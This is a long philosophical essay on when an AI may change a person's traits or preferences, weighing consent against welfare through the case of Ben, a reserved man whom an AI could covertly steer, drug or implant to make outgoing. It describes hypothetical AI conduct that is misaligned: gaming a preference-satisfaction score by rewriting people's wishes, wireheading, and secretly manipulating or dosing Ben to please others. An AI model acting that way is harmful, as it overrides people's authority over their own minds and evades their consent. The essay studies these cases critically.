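# When an AI may change a person: consent, welfare and the limits on acting on preferences about human traits

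## How an AI that serves preferences can end up changing people

Many AI systems are designed, roughly, to find out what people prefer and then act so that they get more of it. Examples include recommenders that learn what their users like and assistants trained on people's ratings of their answers. The same aim looks attractive for far more capable systems, because nobody has to write down in advance everything that matters to people. But people's preferences depend on their traits, and an AI that talks with them every day or helps choose their medicines can change those traits.

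In this report, a *modification* is a lasting change that an AI brings about in a person's traits, values, preferences or capacities, and the *target* is the person who would change. A *trait* is a fairly stable feature of someone, such as temperament, sexual orientation, ability or moral disposition. When does a modification wrong the target, and what could make it permissible? People tend to appeal either to the target's consent or to the target's welfare, and these can conflict.

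### Changing the world or changing the person

Suppose a woman has ten wishes and four of them have come true. The other six include a bigger flat and a job nearer home. An AI has the task of raising the share of her wishes that come true, which starts at 40%. It could raise the share to 60% by finding her the flat and the job. Or it could raise it to 100% by changing her so that she no longer cares about any of the six things she lacks. She would then have only four wishes, all fulfilled, but would still live in the small flat and have the long commute.

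Counting fulfilled wishes instead of taking their share would fix this particular case, because six is more than four. But the AI could then give her twenty new wishes that are already fulfilled, such as a wish that rivers run downhill, and finish with 24 fulfilled wishes out of 30 without having got her anything. Both scores use the wishes she has at the end, which the AI can influence. Formal models of changing preferences try to handle this problem.

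People often close the gap between what they want and what they have by changing what they want. Someone who cannot get a promotion may eventually stop wanting it. Philosophers call this adaptive preference formation, and it is not sinister in itself. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggests that recommendation algorithms can encourage it by choosing in advance which options a person sees. An AI scored on satisfying preferences adds an outside party whose score rises when a person loses an unmet wish.

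In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagined a machine extremely good at achieving whatever goal its programmers had given it, and asked what it would do if that goal were to satisfy human desires as fully as possible. They thought it could probably do this better by rewiring people's brains so that lying quietly on the ground satisfies them completely than by building and maintaining a planet-wide utopia to suit their current desires. One reason is that a single person's preferences are often incoherent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no world can suit all three preferences, but a machine can rewrite them. The other reason is that different people's preferences conflict. If two people want the same prize, one must lose, unless the machine makes them want different things.

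Muehlhauser and Helm count a desire as satisfied only if the thing desired really happens, not if the person merely believes it has. The people lying on the ground therefore have what they want. This rules out the easiest objection, that the machine has trapped them in an illusion, so readers who still object, as most will, need a different reason.

The best-known examples of this worry come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI with the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While its abilities are modest, it can do this only in roughly the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, showing a delightful personality and making money. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, recounts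 another example in its commentary on the book. An AI with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent smile. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*. The AI achieves the goal its programmers stated, but in a way they would have rejected had they thought of it. Bostrom did not think that a better understanding of what people mean would prevent this. The AI may fully understand that the programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, and it uses what they meant only as information in pursuing that goal.

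These thought experiments assume a machine that has enormous power and takes its goal literally. Muehlhauser and Helm say their argument rests on those two properties, and it is reasonable to doubt that real systems will have either. The IEET commentary mentions critics who think only one style of AI would take goals literally, and that developers need not adopt it. The case of the ten wishes applies even without these properties, because it requires only a system that can affect what people want and a score that improves when they want something easier.

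Ordinary chatbots can already affect what people want, at least on a small scale. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. Talking with the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whether or not they had chosen one at the start. In a further study of 981 people over 28 days, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, daily conversations moved preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. These studies show a shift in one preference over a month at most, which is much smaller than a change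 of temperament. But the shift makes people easier for an AI to please, because they become more willing to confide in one.

### Ben's case

So far, the AI has changed only the person who has the wish. Now suppose the woman wishes her brother Ben were more outgoing. The AI could remove her wish, as before, or it could change Ben. Philosophers call a preference about how somebody else should be or live an external preference. An AI that acts on one may change a person who had no complaint about how things were.

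Ben is a healthy adult man. He says little in company, has two close friends, leaves parties early when he goes at all, and likes his evenings alone. He has not asked anyone to help him change. His family and neighbours would prefer him to be outgoing. His mother believes he is missing out, his sister wants company at family gatherings, and the neighbours want more help with the street party. His family and neighbours all rely on the same AI to manage their calendars and messages, and Ben talks to it most days too.

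Suppose twelve of these people each want Ben to be outgoing, while Ben wants to stay as he is. At the start, one of the thirteen wishes is met. If the AI gets Ben to act sociably while he still dislikes it, and the others are content with the act, twelve are met. If it changes him so deeply that he is glad to be outgoing, his own wish changes and all thirteen are met. An AI scored on the number of wishes met therefore has a reason to prefer the deeper change, because it removes the last objection. The AI could also meet all thirteen by altering the others until they stopped minding, but that would mean changing twelve people instead of one.

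The AI has three possible means, and the most ordinary is conversation. Over several months, it can mention invitations warmly, praise Ben whenever he has been out, let the subject of quiet evenings drop, and, without saying anything false, pass on stories about shy people who were glad they made the effort.

Something like this exists for volunteers. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* (Stieger, Nißen and colleagues, 2018) describes the plan for a randomised trial of a chatbot that coaches people to change their own personality. A later paper, *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?*, summarises the results. The trial had 1,523 adult participants, of whom 24.6%, or about 375, wanted to become more extraverted. The coaching lasted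 three months, with two chatbot sessions a day of explanation, behavioural tasks, feedback and encouragement. Those who received it reported greater change in the trait they wanted to change. This is decent evidence that a fairly simple program can help a willing person become more outgoing, by their own account. It remains an open question whether months of unannounced steering would work on Ben, who likes himself as he is and is not willing to change.

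The second means is a drug, which exists only in a rough form. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* describes a meta-analysis of 207 clinical intervention studies that found marked changes in personality over an average of 24 weeks. The largest change was a fall in neuroticism, the tendency toward negative emotions, and the next largest was a rise in extraversion. This literature includes drug treatments as well as psychotherapy, but the averages do not isolate the effect of the drugs, and the changes were side effects of treating mental health problems. A pill that reliably makes a healthy, reserved man sociable, with few other effects, is still hypothetical.

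A neural device is the most speculative of the three. Surgeons already implant electrodes in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, but a device that could raise a person's sociability and hold it at the new level does not yet exist. The case includes one because it would require the least of Ben, who would not have to be persuaded of anything or even remember a daily dose.

Suppose the outcome is the same whichever means the AI uses. A year later, Ben enjoys company, has more friends, and says he is glad about it.

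### Autonomy, welfare and rights

Ben's sister might now say that he is better off. One of his two old friends might answer that it was for Ben to decide. The sister is talking about his welfare and the friend about his *autonomy*, a word with two senses that we need to distinguish in this dispute.

*Autonomy as sovereignty* is a person's authority to decide what others may do to their body and mind, whether or not they decide well. *Autonomy as self-government* is the capacity to form, examine and act on values of one's own, and people have it to different degrees. Prunkl defines autonomy in this second sense, as an effective capacity for self-governance, and splits it into two conditions: authenticity, meaning that a person's values and reasons are their own and do not come from manipulative or distorting influences, and agency, meaning that the person can act on them and has meaningful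 options. The new Ben has plenty of agency, and the invitations he gets probably give him more options than he had before. But the authenticity of his values is in doubt, because the AI produced the liking for company that he now acts on.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that the capacity for self-determination grounds the right to it, but that the right does not grow with the capacity. Any adult with enough of the capacity has the full right, and someone who falls short of that level, through age or disability, still has a right to take part in governing their own life. So Ben's authority over his own life does not depend on how well he uses it. If he accepted a brain implant on a whim after one humiliating party, he would be exercising his authority while governing himself rather badly. If the AI secretly quieted an old fear that had always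 kept him from thinking clearly about other people, it might improve his self-government while overriding his authority.

*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers usually sort theories of it into three families. On pleasure theories, a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs suffering in it. On desire-satisfaction theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On objective-list theories, certain things, often including friendship and knowledge, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. The change in Ben could be good for him on all three, for different reasons, but this is hardest to judge on desire-satisfaction theories. Quiet evenings satisfied the old Ben and would bore the new one, so the verdict depends on which Ben's desires set the standard.

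A *right*, in the sense that matters for consent, is a claim that a person has against others and can waive. If Ben has a right that nobody alter his temperament, then other people owe it to him to leave his temperament alone, and he can release them from that duty by agreeing to the change. The release is a *waiver*. It can be narrow: Ben might accept the coaching and refuse the implant. His mother cannot waive the claim for him by wanting the change very much, and twelve neighbours and relatives cannot do it by outnumbering him. (Some philosophers hold that there are a few rights, such as the right not to be a slave, that even their holder cannot waive.)

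A right that can be waived need not be absolute. Laitinen and Sahlgren think the duty to respect autonomy is stringent and that only weightier considerations can override it. They also deny that present AI systems are moral agents, so on their view the AI that talks to Ben cannot owe him anything, and the duties belong to the people responsible for it. These would include the company that designed the system and the relatives and neighbours who used it on him.

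## How benefit and consent justify a change in different ways

Ben's sister thinks he is better off, and his old friend thinks it was for Ben to decide. We can turn each view into a test that an AI could apply before changing someone.

The sister is offering a *welfare-based justification*, which holds that a change is permissible because it makes the person's life go better. To apply it, the AI has to forecast Ben's life with and without the change, then compare the two using a theory of welfare. If his life would go better with the change, the AI may make it. Ben's refusal has no special standing. Under a pleasure theory, it matters only if being overruled would upset him. Under a desire theory, overruling him leaves one desire unfulfilled, which is weighed along with his others.

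The friend argues that the change is permissible because Ben validly authorised it, which is a *consent-based justification*. To assess it, the AI needs to know what Ben agreed to and whether he had the capacity to decide, understood enough, and was free from coercion and manipulation.

The benefit test fails when the forecast or the theory of welfare is wrong. The consent test fails when the person agreed because of pressure or trickery, and it can't be applied when the person is unconscious or a small child. Consent also never shows that a change is a good idea. If Ben agrees to become outgoing, he has no complaint about the change, but the AI still needs a reason to make it.

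| Case | What happens to Ben | Benefit test | Consent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and benefit | He asks for coaching and enjoys his new social life | Permits | Permits |
| Consent and harm | He accepts an implant to please his sister, knowing it will probably make him less happy, and it does | Forbids | Permits |
| Benefit without consent | The AI steers him for months without telling him, and his life improves | Permits | Forbids |
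| Harm without consent | The AI steers him for months without telling him, and he ends up lonelier | Forbids | Forbids |

The tests disagree in the two middle rows. An AI that serves Ben's family is most likely to end up in the third row, because a confident forecast makes asking him seem pointless, and he might say no. The volunteers in the coaching trial by Stieger and colleagues belong in the first row, since they signed up and, by their own account, changed in the way they wanted. Their case therefore can't be used to determine whether benefit or consent justified the change.

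Both tests concern only Ben. The neighbours' wish for help with the street party is not part of either, so anyone who wants to change people for the sake of others, for example through compulsory moral enhancement, needs a separate argument.

### Agreement as a waiver or as evidence

Ben's answer should matter even to someone who cares only about his welfare, because people usually have some idea of what will suit them. If he says yes to coaching, that is evidence that coaching will do him good. Treating his yes as evidence is quite different from treating it as a waiver.

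Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that an outgoing life would be better for Ben, but he says no when it asks him. Reserved people often refuse such changes, including many who would have been glad of them. Say that 60% of those who would benefit refuse, and 90% of those who would not benefit. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, then puts the chance that Ben would benefit at 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.09), or about 86%. His refusal has lowered the AI's estimate by only four percentage points, so the AI will probably go ahead.

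If Ben's messages and sleep records predicted his welfare better than his answers did, the AI might even stop asking him. But those records cannot replace a waiver, which only Ben can give. If he agrees to coaching with a clear head and then hates the result, his agreement was poor evidence that it would benefit him, but it was still a valid waiver, so the AI did not wrong him by providing the coaching.

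Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, draws a similar distinction using a stroke patient who needs a feeding tube to survive. The patient understands that the operation has minimal risks and substantial benefits, but he refuses because he does not think it is worth the risk. A doctor who operates anyway may have weighed his refusal carefully and judged that other considerations outweighed it. Groll argues that she still treated his will as the wrong kind of reason. A person's will is *substantially decisive* when it is one consideration among others and outweighs them, and *structurally decisive* when it settles the matter, so that nobody may weigh other facts about the person's good against it.

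Groll therefore claims that you can disrespect someone's will even while doing what he wants because he wants it. A doctor who holds back only because the patient's refusal slightly outweighed the expected benefit would have operated had that benefit been a little larger. The same goes for an AI that leaves Ben alone because its estimate of the benefit fell just below some threshold. Van Oosterum groups Groll with other philosophers who use what he calls the exclusionary strategy. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, and on this strategy a competent person's refusal rules out appeals to his own good.

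Groll also noticed that many definitions of paternalism require the paternalist to act against the other person's will, so they don't cover secret interference. In his example, Sabina treats her friend Ernest paternalistically by secretly paying off his debts. Ernest would be very upset if he knew, but the possibility has never occurred to him, so he has no will on the matter for her to oppose. Likewise, a surgeon does not avoid paternalism by never telling the patient that he needs an operation, and the AI could not defend months of covert steering by pointing out that Ben never said no.

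Consent can matter even to people who do not already believe in rights. Meacham (2022), in *Utilitarianism, Altruism, and Consent*, shows that it matters separately from benefit even within utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right only if it produces the greatest total welfare. Suppose a parent can work a week of overtime to buy a child a birthday present. Without the overtime, each has 10 units of welfare, for a total of 20. With it, the parent has 8 and the child 11, for a total of 19. Utilitarianism therefore forbids working overtime for the present, which most people find absurd.

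The usual explanation is that people may disregard their own welfare when deciding what to do. Meacham thinks consent explains it, because we may disregard the losses of anyone who agrees to bear them. He also thinks they can choose how large a loss to accept. If the parent is willing to give up two units, we don't count those two, and the week of overtime scores 10 + 11 = 21, against 20 for staying home.

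Meacham's principle explains fairly well why a harmful change with consent could be permissible. If Ben knowingly accepts duller evenings for his sister's sake, his loss no longer counts against the change. But the principle protects him much less when he refuses, because it only requires that his losses count in full. A utilitarian who accepts it may still change him if twelve other people would gain more than he loses, or if the AI is right that Ben himself will gain. Ruling this out requires a different kind of constraint, such as the one in a hybrid theory Meacham mentions in passing, in which people maximise welfare only within the limits that rights set.

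### One change, several verdicts

The benefit test needs a theory of welfare, and the theories can disagree about the same change. Suppose the outgoing Ben laughs more and worries less. He also sees little of his two old friends, having acquired a dozen acquaintances, and he no longer spends his evenings reading history. A pleasure theory approves. An objective-list theory that gives most weight to close friendship and knowledge does not, though a different list, with community life near the top, might. A desire-satisfaction theory gives no answer until somebody decides which desires to use. Suppose we score both lives out of ten:

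| | Quiet life | Outgoing life |
|---|---|---|
| By Ben's desires before the change | 8 | 3 |
| By Ben's desires after the change | 2 | 9 |

Ben loses five points from the change if we score it by his old desires, and gains seven if we score it by his new ones. If we instead score each life by the desires he has while living it, the change is a slight improvement, from 8 to 9.

It would be unwise to have an AI use any of these methods unmodified. If the later desires set the standard, almost any thorough enough change will pass, because the AI installs those desires. (Whether Ben's later gladness could justify the change in some other way is a separate question, about retrospective endorsement.) Scoring each life by its own desires has the same weakness, as in the case of the ten wishes. The AI can't alter the earlier desires if it records them before it starts, but judging by them counts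 too many changes as harmful. Many parents lead lives that would have appalled them at nineteen, yet few conclude that parenthood was bad for them.

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on how far a basic theorem of welfare economics still holds once AI is very capable, raises the same difficulty. As long as people's preferences are stable, informed and free from manipulation, economists can count autonomy as one more thing people want. But autonomy is also a condition under which people form and express preferences. If an AI interferes with that condition, preference scores, including the score for autonomy, stop being a reliable guide to welfare. An AI could make Ben stop caring whether anyone asks him before changing him, and his welfare, as measured by his preferences, would then not fall if nobody asked.

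Pleasure and objective-list theories avoid this problem because their standards don't change when Ben's values do. But someone still has to choose the standard, and Ben's mother could easily write a list on which he does badly. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI systems that aim at human flourishing, asks whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing, and treats the question as underexplored.

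The two tests move closer together if making his own decisions is part of what is good for Ben. Gerald Dworkin notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that if a person's good includes respect for him as an independent agent, then whether interference leaves him better off is partly a moral question, which we can't settle by measuring his health or mood alone. The gap would close completely if infringing a person's autonomy could never make him better off, but that is hard to believe. Someone who tricks a man into taking a pill that cures years of depression may have wronged him, but still seems to have done him good. A more moderate view gives autonomy a large but finite weight, so a large enough benefit outweighs it.

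### Paternalism and the ends a person already has

Dworkin defines paternalism by three conditions: one person interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values. The covert steering of Ben clearly meets the first two. Only his mother's motive fits the third, because his sister wants company and the neighbours want help. An AI that changes Ben to satisfy all of them is mostly using him for other people's purposes rather than being paternalistic. Even if the change also makes him happier, his welfare is not the reason for it.

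Even if the AI did act only for Ben's good, defenders of paternalism would disagree about how much it could do. *Soft* paternalists would interfere only to find out whether he is acting voluntarily and knows the relevant facts, and would then let him choose. *Hard* paternalists would sometimes overrule a voluntary and informed choice. Dworkin draws a second distinction, which matters more here. *Weak* paternalists correct only the means people choose, when those means would defeat people's own ends. They would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet if he values safety above convenience. *Strong* paternalists would also make him wear one if he most values the wind in his hair, because they think this end is mistaken.

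If an AI made Ben, a contented, reserved man, outgoing, that would be an extreme form of strong paternalism. A strong paternalist who makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet doesn't take away his wish to feel the wind in his hair, but the AI would remove Ben's wish to stay reserved.

Even people sympathetic to paternalism often don't go this far. Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends outright bans, including one on cigarettes, on the grounds that people predictably reason badly about how to get what they want. But she requires that a ban serve the long-term ends people already have, that it work, that its benefits exceed its costs, and that no more efficient measure be available. Supporters of nudging, who want to arrange choices so that people are more likely to pick what is good for them, likewise appeal to what people themselves consider good for them. These arguments don't support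 changing Ben's ends. They would support interfering only if Ben, underneath, already wanted more company, though an AI that knew him very well might claim to have found that he did.

### If an AI knows Ben better than he does

The best-known argument for letting competent adults run their own lives is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and much of it concerns knowledge. Mill thought that each person cares more about his own well-being than nearly anyone else does, and knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than an outsider can. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or misapplied. A society that overrules people for their own good will therefore tend to do it badly.

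Jonathan Riley, writing on Mill's ban on paternalism, calls this the provisional epistemic argument and reports that Mill considered it his most important one. As Riley states it, a competent person is not always prudent but is still the best judge of her own good as she conceives it, so long as she has any readily available public information that is relevant. If she lacks it, others may need to supply it. Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. We may pull him back if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river, but if the bridge is merely risky, we should warn him and let him decide.

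Mill argues that people misjudge their own good less often than others would misjudge it for them. A well-informed AI could be an exception. Suppose Ben told the AI before each of his last twenty parties that he would have a miserable time, but said the next morning that he had enjoyed fourteen of them. The AI could then rely on Ben's own history instead of general assumptions about reserved men, and predict his feelings more accurately than he has.

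In *Liberal AI* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose well despite missing information and predictable biases. He thinks they could raise welfare while preserving autonomy, as he had already argued for consumers in *Brave new world?* (2025). He wants to keep a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things, and he wants legal safeguards because ill-informed or self-interested actors could use the engines, and because the engines could manipulate people. Helping people choose is much more limited than altering their temperaments. But Brendan McCord points out in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* that if the case for free choice is that the chooser knows best, and AI comes to know better, the case gets weaker every time the AI improves.

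I think two parts of Mill's argument still hold. One concerns what outsiders aim at, rather than what they know. Mill complained that when the public interferes with someone's private conduct, it usually consults its own tastes and convenience. Knowing the person better doesn't fix that. An AI that knows Ben thoroughly and aims to satisfy his family and neighbours will be better at changing him to suit them.

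The AI can also share what it knows by telling Ben about the fourteen parties. Mill accepted that people may press even unwelcome advice on each other, provided the person concerned makes the final decision. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests that AI systems should ask questions that help people inquire for themselves, instead of nudging them toward a choice someone else has judged right. So knowing more than Ben is a reason to speak to him well before it is a reason to overrule him. The case is harder if Ben understands everything the AI tells him and still wants to stay as he is, while the AI still predicts that he would be happier changed, because Mill's argument from knowledge then gives little support for leaving the decision to Ben.

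### Other reasons to respect a refusal

Mill also held that people develop perception, judgment and even moral preference only by making choices, much as muscles develop through use. McCord builds his reply to Sunstein on this. Someone who lets a choice engine pick her car may well get a better car. If she does the same with every important decision for ten years, she can still formally refuse the engine's choices, but she has lost the practice she would need to use judgment in refusing. He cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students using ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work and 17% lower on exams they took without it. The result is suggestive, but losing practice at school exercises differs from losing the ability to decide how to live.

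The value of practice is a strong reason against an AI that takes over people's decisions year after year, but it gives Ben little protection against a single well-aimed change. Mill described *On Liberty* as a textbook of one truth, the importance of letting many types of character develop freely. *The Arguments of On Liberty* (Turner, 2020) describes how much work scholars have put into showing that this ideal could justify an absolute rule against paternalism. But the ideal opposes interference only where the interference stunts someone. A single dose of a sociability drug might leave Ben's judgment just as good as before, and one that also reduced his anxiety might improve it.

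Letting people decide for themselves also limits how many people a single mistake can affect. Suppose a million people each decide whether to become more outgoing, and each has an independent 20% chance of getting it wrong. Very close to 200,000 of them will. Now suppose one AI decides for all of them. It has a 5% chance of having misunderstood something basic about what makes lives go well, in which case it gets everyone wrong, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. The expected number of errors falls to 50,000, but there is a 5% chance of a million errors. If that happened, there might also be nobody left living the other way from whom to learn that it was a mistake. Mill wanted different "experiments of living" partly because people are fallible and need comparisons.

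Real people's errors are not independent, because people copy each other and see the same advertisements, so the real contrast is less sharp than in these numbers. A developer could also reduce the danger by using several unrelated systems, or by making only changes that people can undo. I think this is a good argument against modifying millions of people, but it does not explain what Ben could complain about if he were the only person changed.

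We may also be unable to check whether the AI knows Ben as well as it seems to. If it forecasts how much he will enjoy parties that he chooses to attend, and does not interfere, its record is evidence of how well it knows him. Its forecast that he will be glad to have become outgoing doesn't provide the same evidence, because the AI helps make it true. If the modification works, Ben will be glad whether or not the AI understood the man he was before. McCord sees a slower version of this in choice engines, which steer people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and free from bias, but also determine what counts as a bias. As people follow an engine's recommendations, their preferences move toward its model of them, and the model appears more accurate.

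This seems the strongest of the three reasons, at least for now. It applies to one person as much as to a million, and it casts doubt on the forecast that the benefit test most depends on. But it could weaken too, if researchers find ways to inspect what information a system has about a person, or to compare its forecasts with what similar people say after changing of their own accord.

Someone who thinks Ben's refusal should stand even against an AI whose knowledge is beyond doubt needs a reason that doesn't depend on the AI being wrong. In an example from *Identity Threat*, from the London School of Economics, Tina judges that she is better than Ursula at choosing what Ursula should study, and influences the choice accordingly. Ursula might agree that Tina is the better judge and still resent the interference, because being better equipped to choose does not entitle Tina to choose for her.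 Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, separates this objection from the claim that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. The objection appeals to a right of autonomy that holds whatever the consequences, so better forecasting does not weaken it. Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, discusses a version on which overruling a competent adult for her own good always violates a right. This leaves open what could ground such a right.

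### Demski's golems

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, approached the same conflict from the design side. He started from a thought experiment he had discussed with a friend, in which a golem, an artificial creature, suffers terribly at every moment but says it wants to go on living. If you care only about pleasure and suffering, you should kill it, but if you care about what it wants, you should not. The friend was against killing it, but his reason was closer to "it's none of your business".

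To separate that reason from respect for preferences, Demski imagined a *confused golem* that always hates its existence and would prefer to die, but cannot admit this to itself and sincerely believes that it loves life. It might discover the truth after enough reflection, but not for a long time. An agent that acts on underlying preferences would have a reason to kill the golem. Demski thought that killing it would still violate its autonomy. It is acceptable to talk with the golem about what it wants, but not to set out to convince it that it wants to die.

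Ben's case would be similar if he were secretly lonely and had persuaded himself that he likes his evenings alone. An AI that serves hidden preferences would start trying to change him. An AI that respects his autonomy in Demski's sense could ask how he feels about his evenings, and answer honestly if he asked what it had noticed, but it could not plan the conversation to change his mind.

Demski suggested that an AI act only on informed consent, rather than measure people's autonomy and maximise it. He roughly defined informed consent as wanting the AI to do something and understanding what will follow if it does. People consent to a range of plans that the AI might follow, some more likely than others. A household robot built this way would sit still until it was confident that its owner had read the instruction booklet, and would then wait for a request. It would not need explicit permission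 for each movement. If asked for coffee, it could add cream if it knew its owner took it, since the owner would reasonably expect that. It could go out for bananas without explaining every remote effect on the weather, but it would need separate consent to choose its route so as to set off a chain of hurricanes and an economic collapse.

Requiring informed consent for changes to people's values is attractive because it rules out most manipulation, which usually works by leaving someone with a false picture of what is going on. Demski was much less worried about people who understand a change to their values and agree to it, though he added that an AI must not pressure them into agreeing.

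One reader objected that autonomy is just another human value. An AI that really learned what people value would respect the autonomy of those who care about it, so the reader saw no reason to impose it on those who don't. Demski answered that the same could be said of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown from humans. Designers still want corrigibility as a separate requirement because the AI may have learned people's values badly, and a consent requirement protects against the same failure. The reader replied that people want corrigibility only as a means, whereas many want autonomy for itself, but accepted that a designer might still build autonomy in as a safeguard. I think Demski's argument is stronger as long as value learning is unreliable, but the reader's objection would apply again if it became reliable.

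Another reader thought that informed consent might be easier to formalise or learn than all of human values, so that even a fairly limited system could behave well. Demski was less hopeful, because a robot applying his definition must infer what people believe and want, which is among the hardest parts of learning their values. He also saw that strict consent is too demanding for some ordinary help. Babies do not agree to have their nappies changed, and nobody can get consent from everyone an action might affect. He wondered about asking only the people an action significantly affects, which in Ben's case would at least identify the right person to ask.

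### Requiring both

In ordinary medicine, a treatment needs both consent and expected benefit. Groll's stroke patient has refused a feeding tube, so his doctor may not insert one, however much good it would do him. Consent is not always enough either. Dworkin lists laws against selling drugs that the government deems ineffective, even to willing buyers, and laws under which consent is no defence to certain assaults. On this mixed view, the AI may change Ben only in the first row of the table, where he agrees and can expect to benefit.

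The two requirements protect against different mistakes. Requiring consent stops a confident doctor from overruling a patient who sees his own life differently, while requiring benefit stops a doctor from harming a patient who agrees out of desperation or on bad advice. Since the doctor and the patient must both approve, a harmful change would happen only if both made a mistake. This safeguard seems especially sensible for a lasting change to someone's temperament, because a mistake may be impossible to undo and the person who chose the change may, in a sense, no longer exist to object.

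But medicine makes exceptions to this view. Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without consent. Surgeons take kidneys from healthy living donors, who bear pain and some risk so that somebody else can benefit. Kidney donation is hard to reconcile with a strict benefit requirement unless "benefit" includes the donor's satisfaction at having helped, and that seems a strange description of why people donate. Ben might similarly decide, after long thought, to become a bit more outgoing because his sister is lonely, even though he expects to enjoy his own life slightly less. An AI that refused to help him because he would not benefit would be preventing him from doing something for her. A looser requirement, that the change should not seriously harm him, would allow the AI to help.

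A patient whose doctor declines to operate can find another doctor. But if a single AI controlled the only means of changing a trait, it could veto the change by judging it bad for Ben. The AI also needs a standard for judging Ben's welfare. If it uses the desires that the change would give him, nearly any change that works will count as beneficial under the mixed view. It is better to use the values Ben holds when he consents, including any wish he has for those values to change.

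## Arguments that unconsented modification violates a right

If Ben's refusal should stand even against an AI that knows him perfectly, he must have a right that the AI would violate by changing him anyway. Philosophers have offered at least five arguments for such a right. Most concern governments, doctors or intruders, but they also apply to an AI, or to the people who run it if an AI cannot have duties.

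A small, beneficial and reversible change tests these arguments better than months of covert steering, which might be wrong for many other reasons. Suppose the AI puts one dose of the sociability drug in Ben's tea without telling him. He becomes slightly happier and slightly more at ease with strangers. The drug has no other effect on him, and a second dose would return him to how he was. If this *small dose* wrongs Ben, the reason can't be that it harms him.

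### Wrongs that do no harm

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out and naps in your bed. The stranger doesn't damage the lock, brings his own sheets, and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, yet most people think he has wronged you. Mill's harm principle, which lets society restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others, has trouble explaining why anyone may forbid the nap. Ripstein proposes replacing it with a sovereignty principle, which he takes from Mill's remark that each individual is sovereign over his body and mind.

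Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, describe a similar intrusion on the body. Someone creeps into your bedroom at night and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. He has wronged you more seriously than if he had just come in and left, so the trespass can't be all that he did wrong.

Someone who thinks that only harm matters could reply that we learn to condemn everyone who breaks into bedrooms because such people are usually dangerous. This is hard to disprove, since we all formed our intuitions in a world where that is true. But it explains only why a general ban is useful, not why you in particular would have a complaint against this intruder or why he would owe you an apology. Some legal philosophers even treat wrongs as more basic than harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The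 Limits of Law* quotes Michael Moore, who thinks we care about harm to unwilling victims because causing it breaches our obligations.

Unlike the napper, who leaves the house as he found it, the AI changes Ben. So if the nap is a wrong, there is at least as strong a case that the small dose is one too.

### Infringing a right and violating it

Someone *infringes* a right by doing what it forbids when its holder has not waived it, and *violates* the right if the infringement also lacks sufficient justification. *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?* (Douglas, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who secretly injects a patient with an effective vaccine that has no side effects. Despite his excellent motives, the doctor infringes the patient's right against bodily interference, but he does not violate it if he has sufficient justification.

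The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an example of a justified infringement of a right. A backpacker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Most people think he may do this but should pay for the furniture afterwards. It would be odd for him to owe the owner anything if the emergency had cancelled the owner's right.

It would be difficult for the AI to justify the small dose in this way. The benefit is slight, and Ben is in the next room, so the AI could ask him. Not asking only ensures that he can't refuse, which is a poor excuse for overriding his right to refuse. So if the small dose infringes a right of Ben's, it almost certainly violates that right too. A much larger benefit, or an emergency in which he couldn't answer, might change this.

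### Owning one's own mind

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) built a political theory on an idea that goes back to John Locke, that people have rights over themselves much like an owner's rights over property. Nozick used it mainly against taxes on earnings, which he thought were on a par with forced labour. For Ben's mind, the argument would be:

1. Each person owns himself, with the same control over himself that an owner has over a house.
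2. A person's mind is part of what he owns.
3. Altering what someone owns without his permission infringes his right, even if the alteration is an improvement.
4. So changing Ben's mind without his permission infringes his right.

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel defended the second premise in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). They argued that people's minds are even more central to who they are than their bodies, so anyone who accepts that people own their bodies has a compelling reason to accept that they own their minds. Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), also argues that self-ownership gives people a right against interference with their minds.

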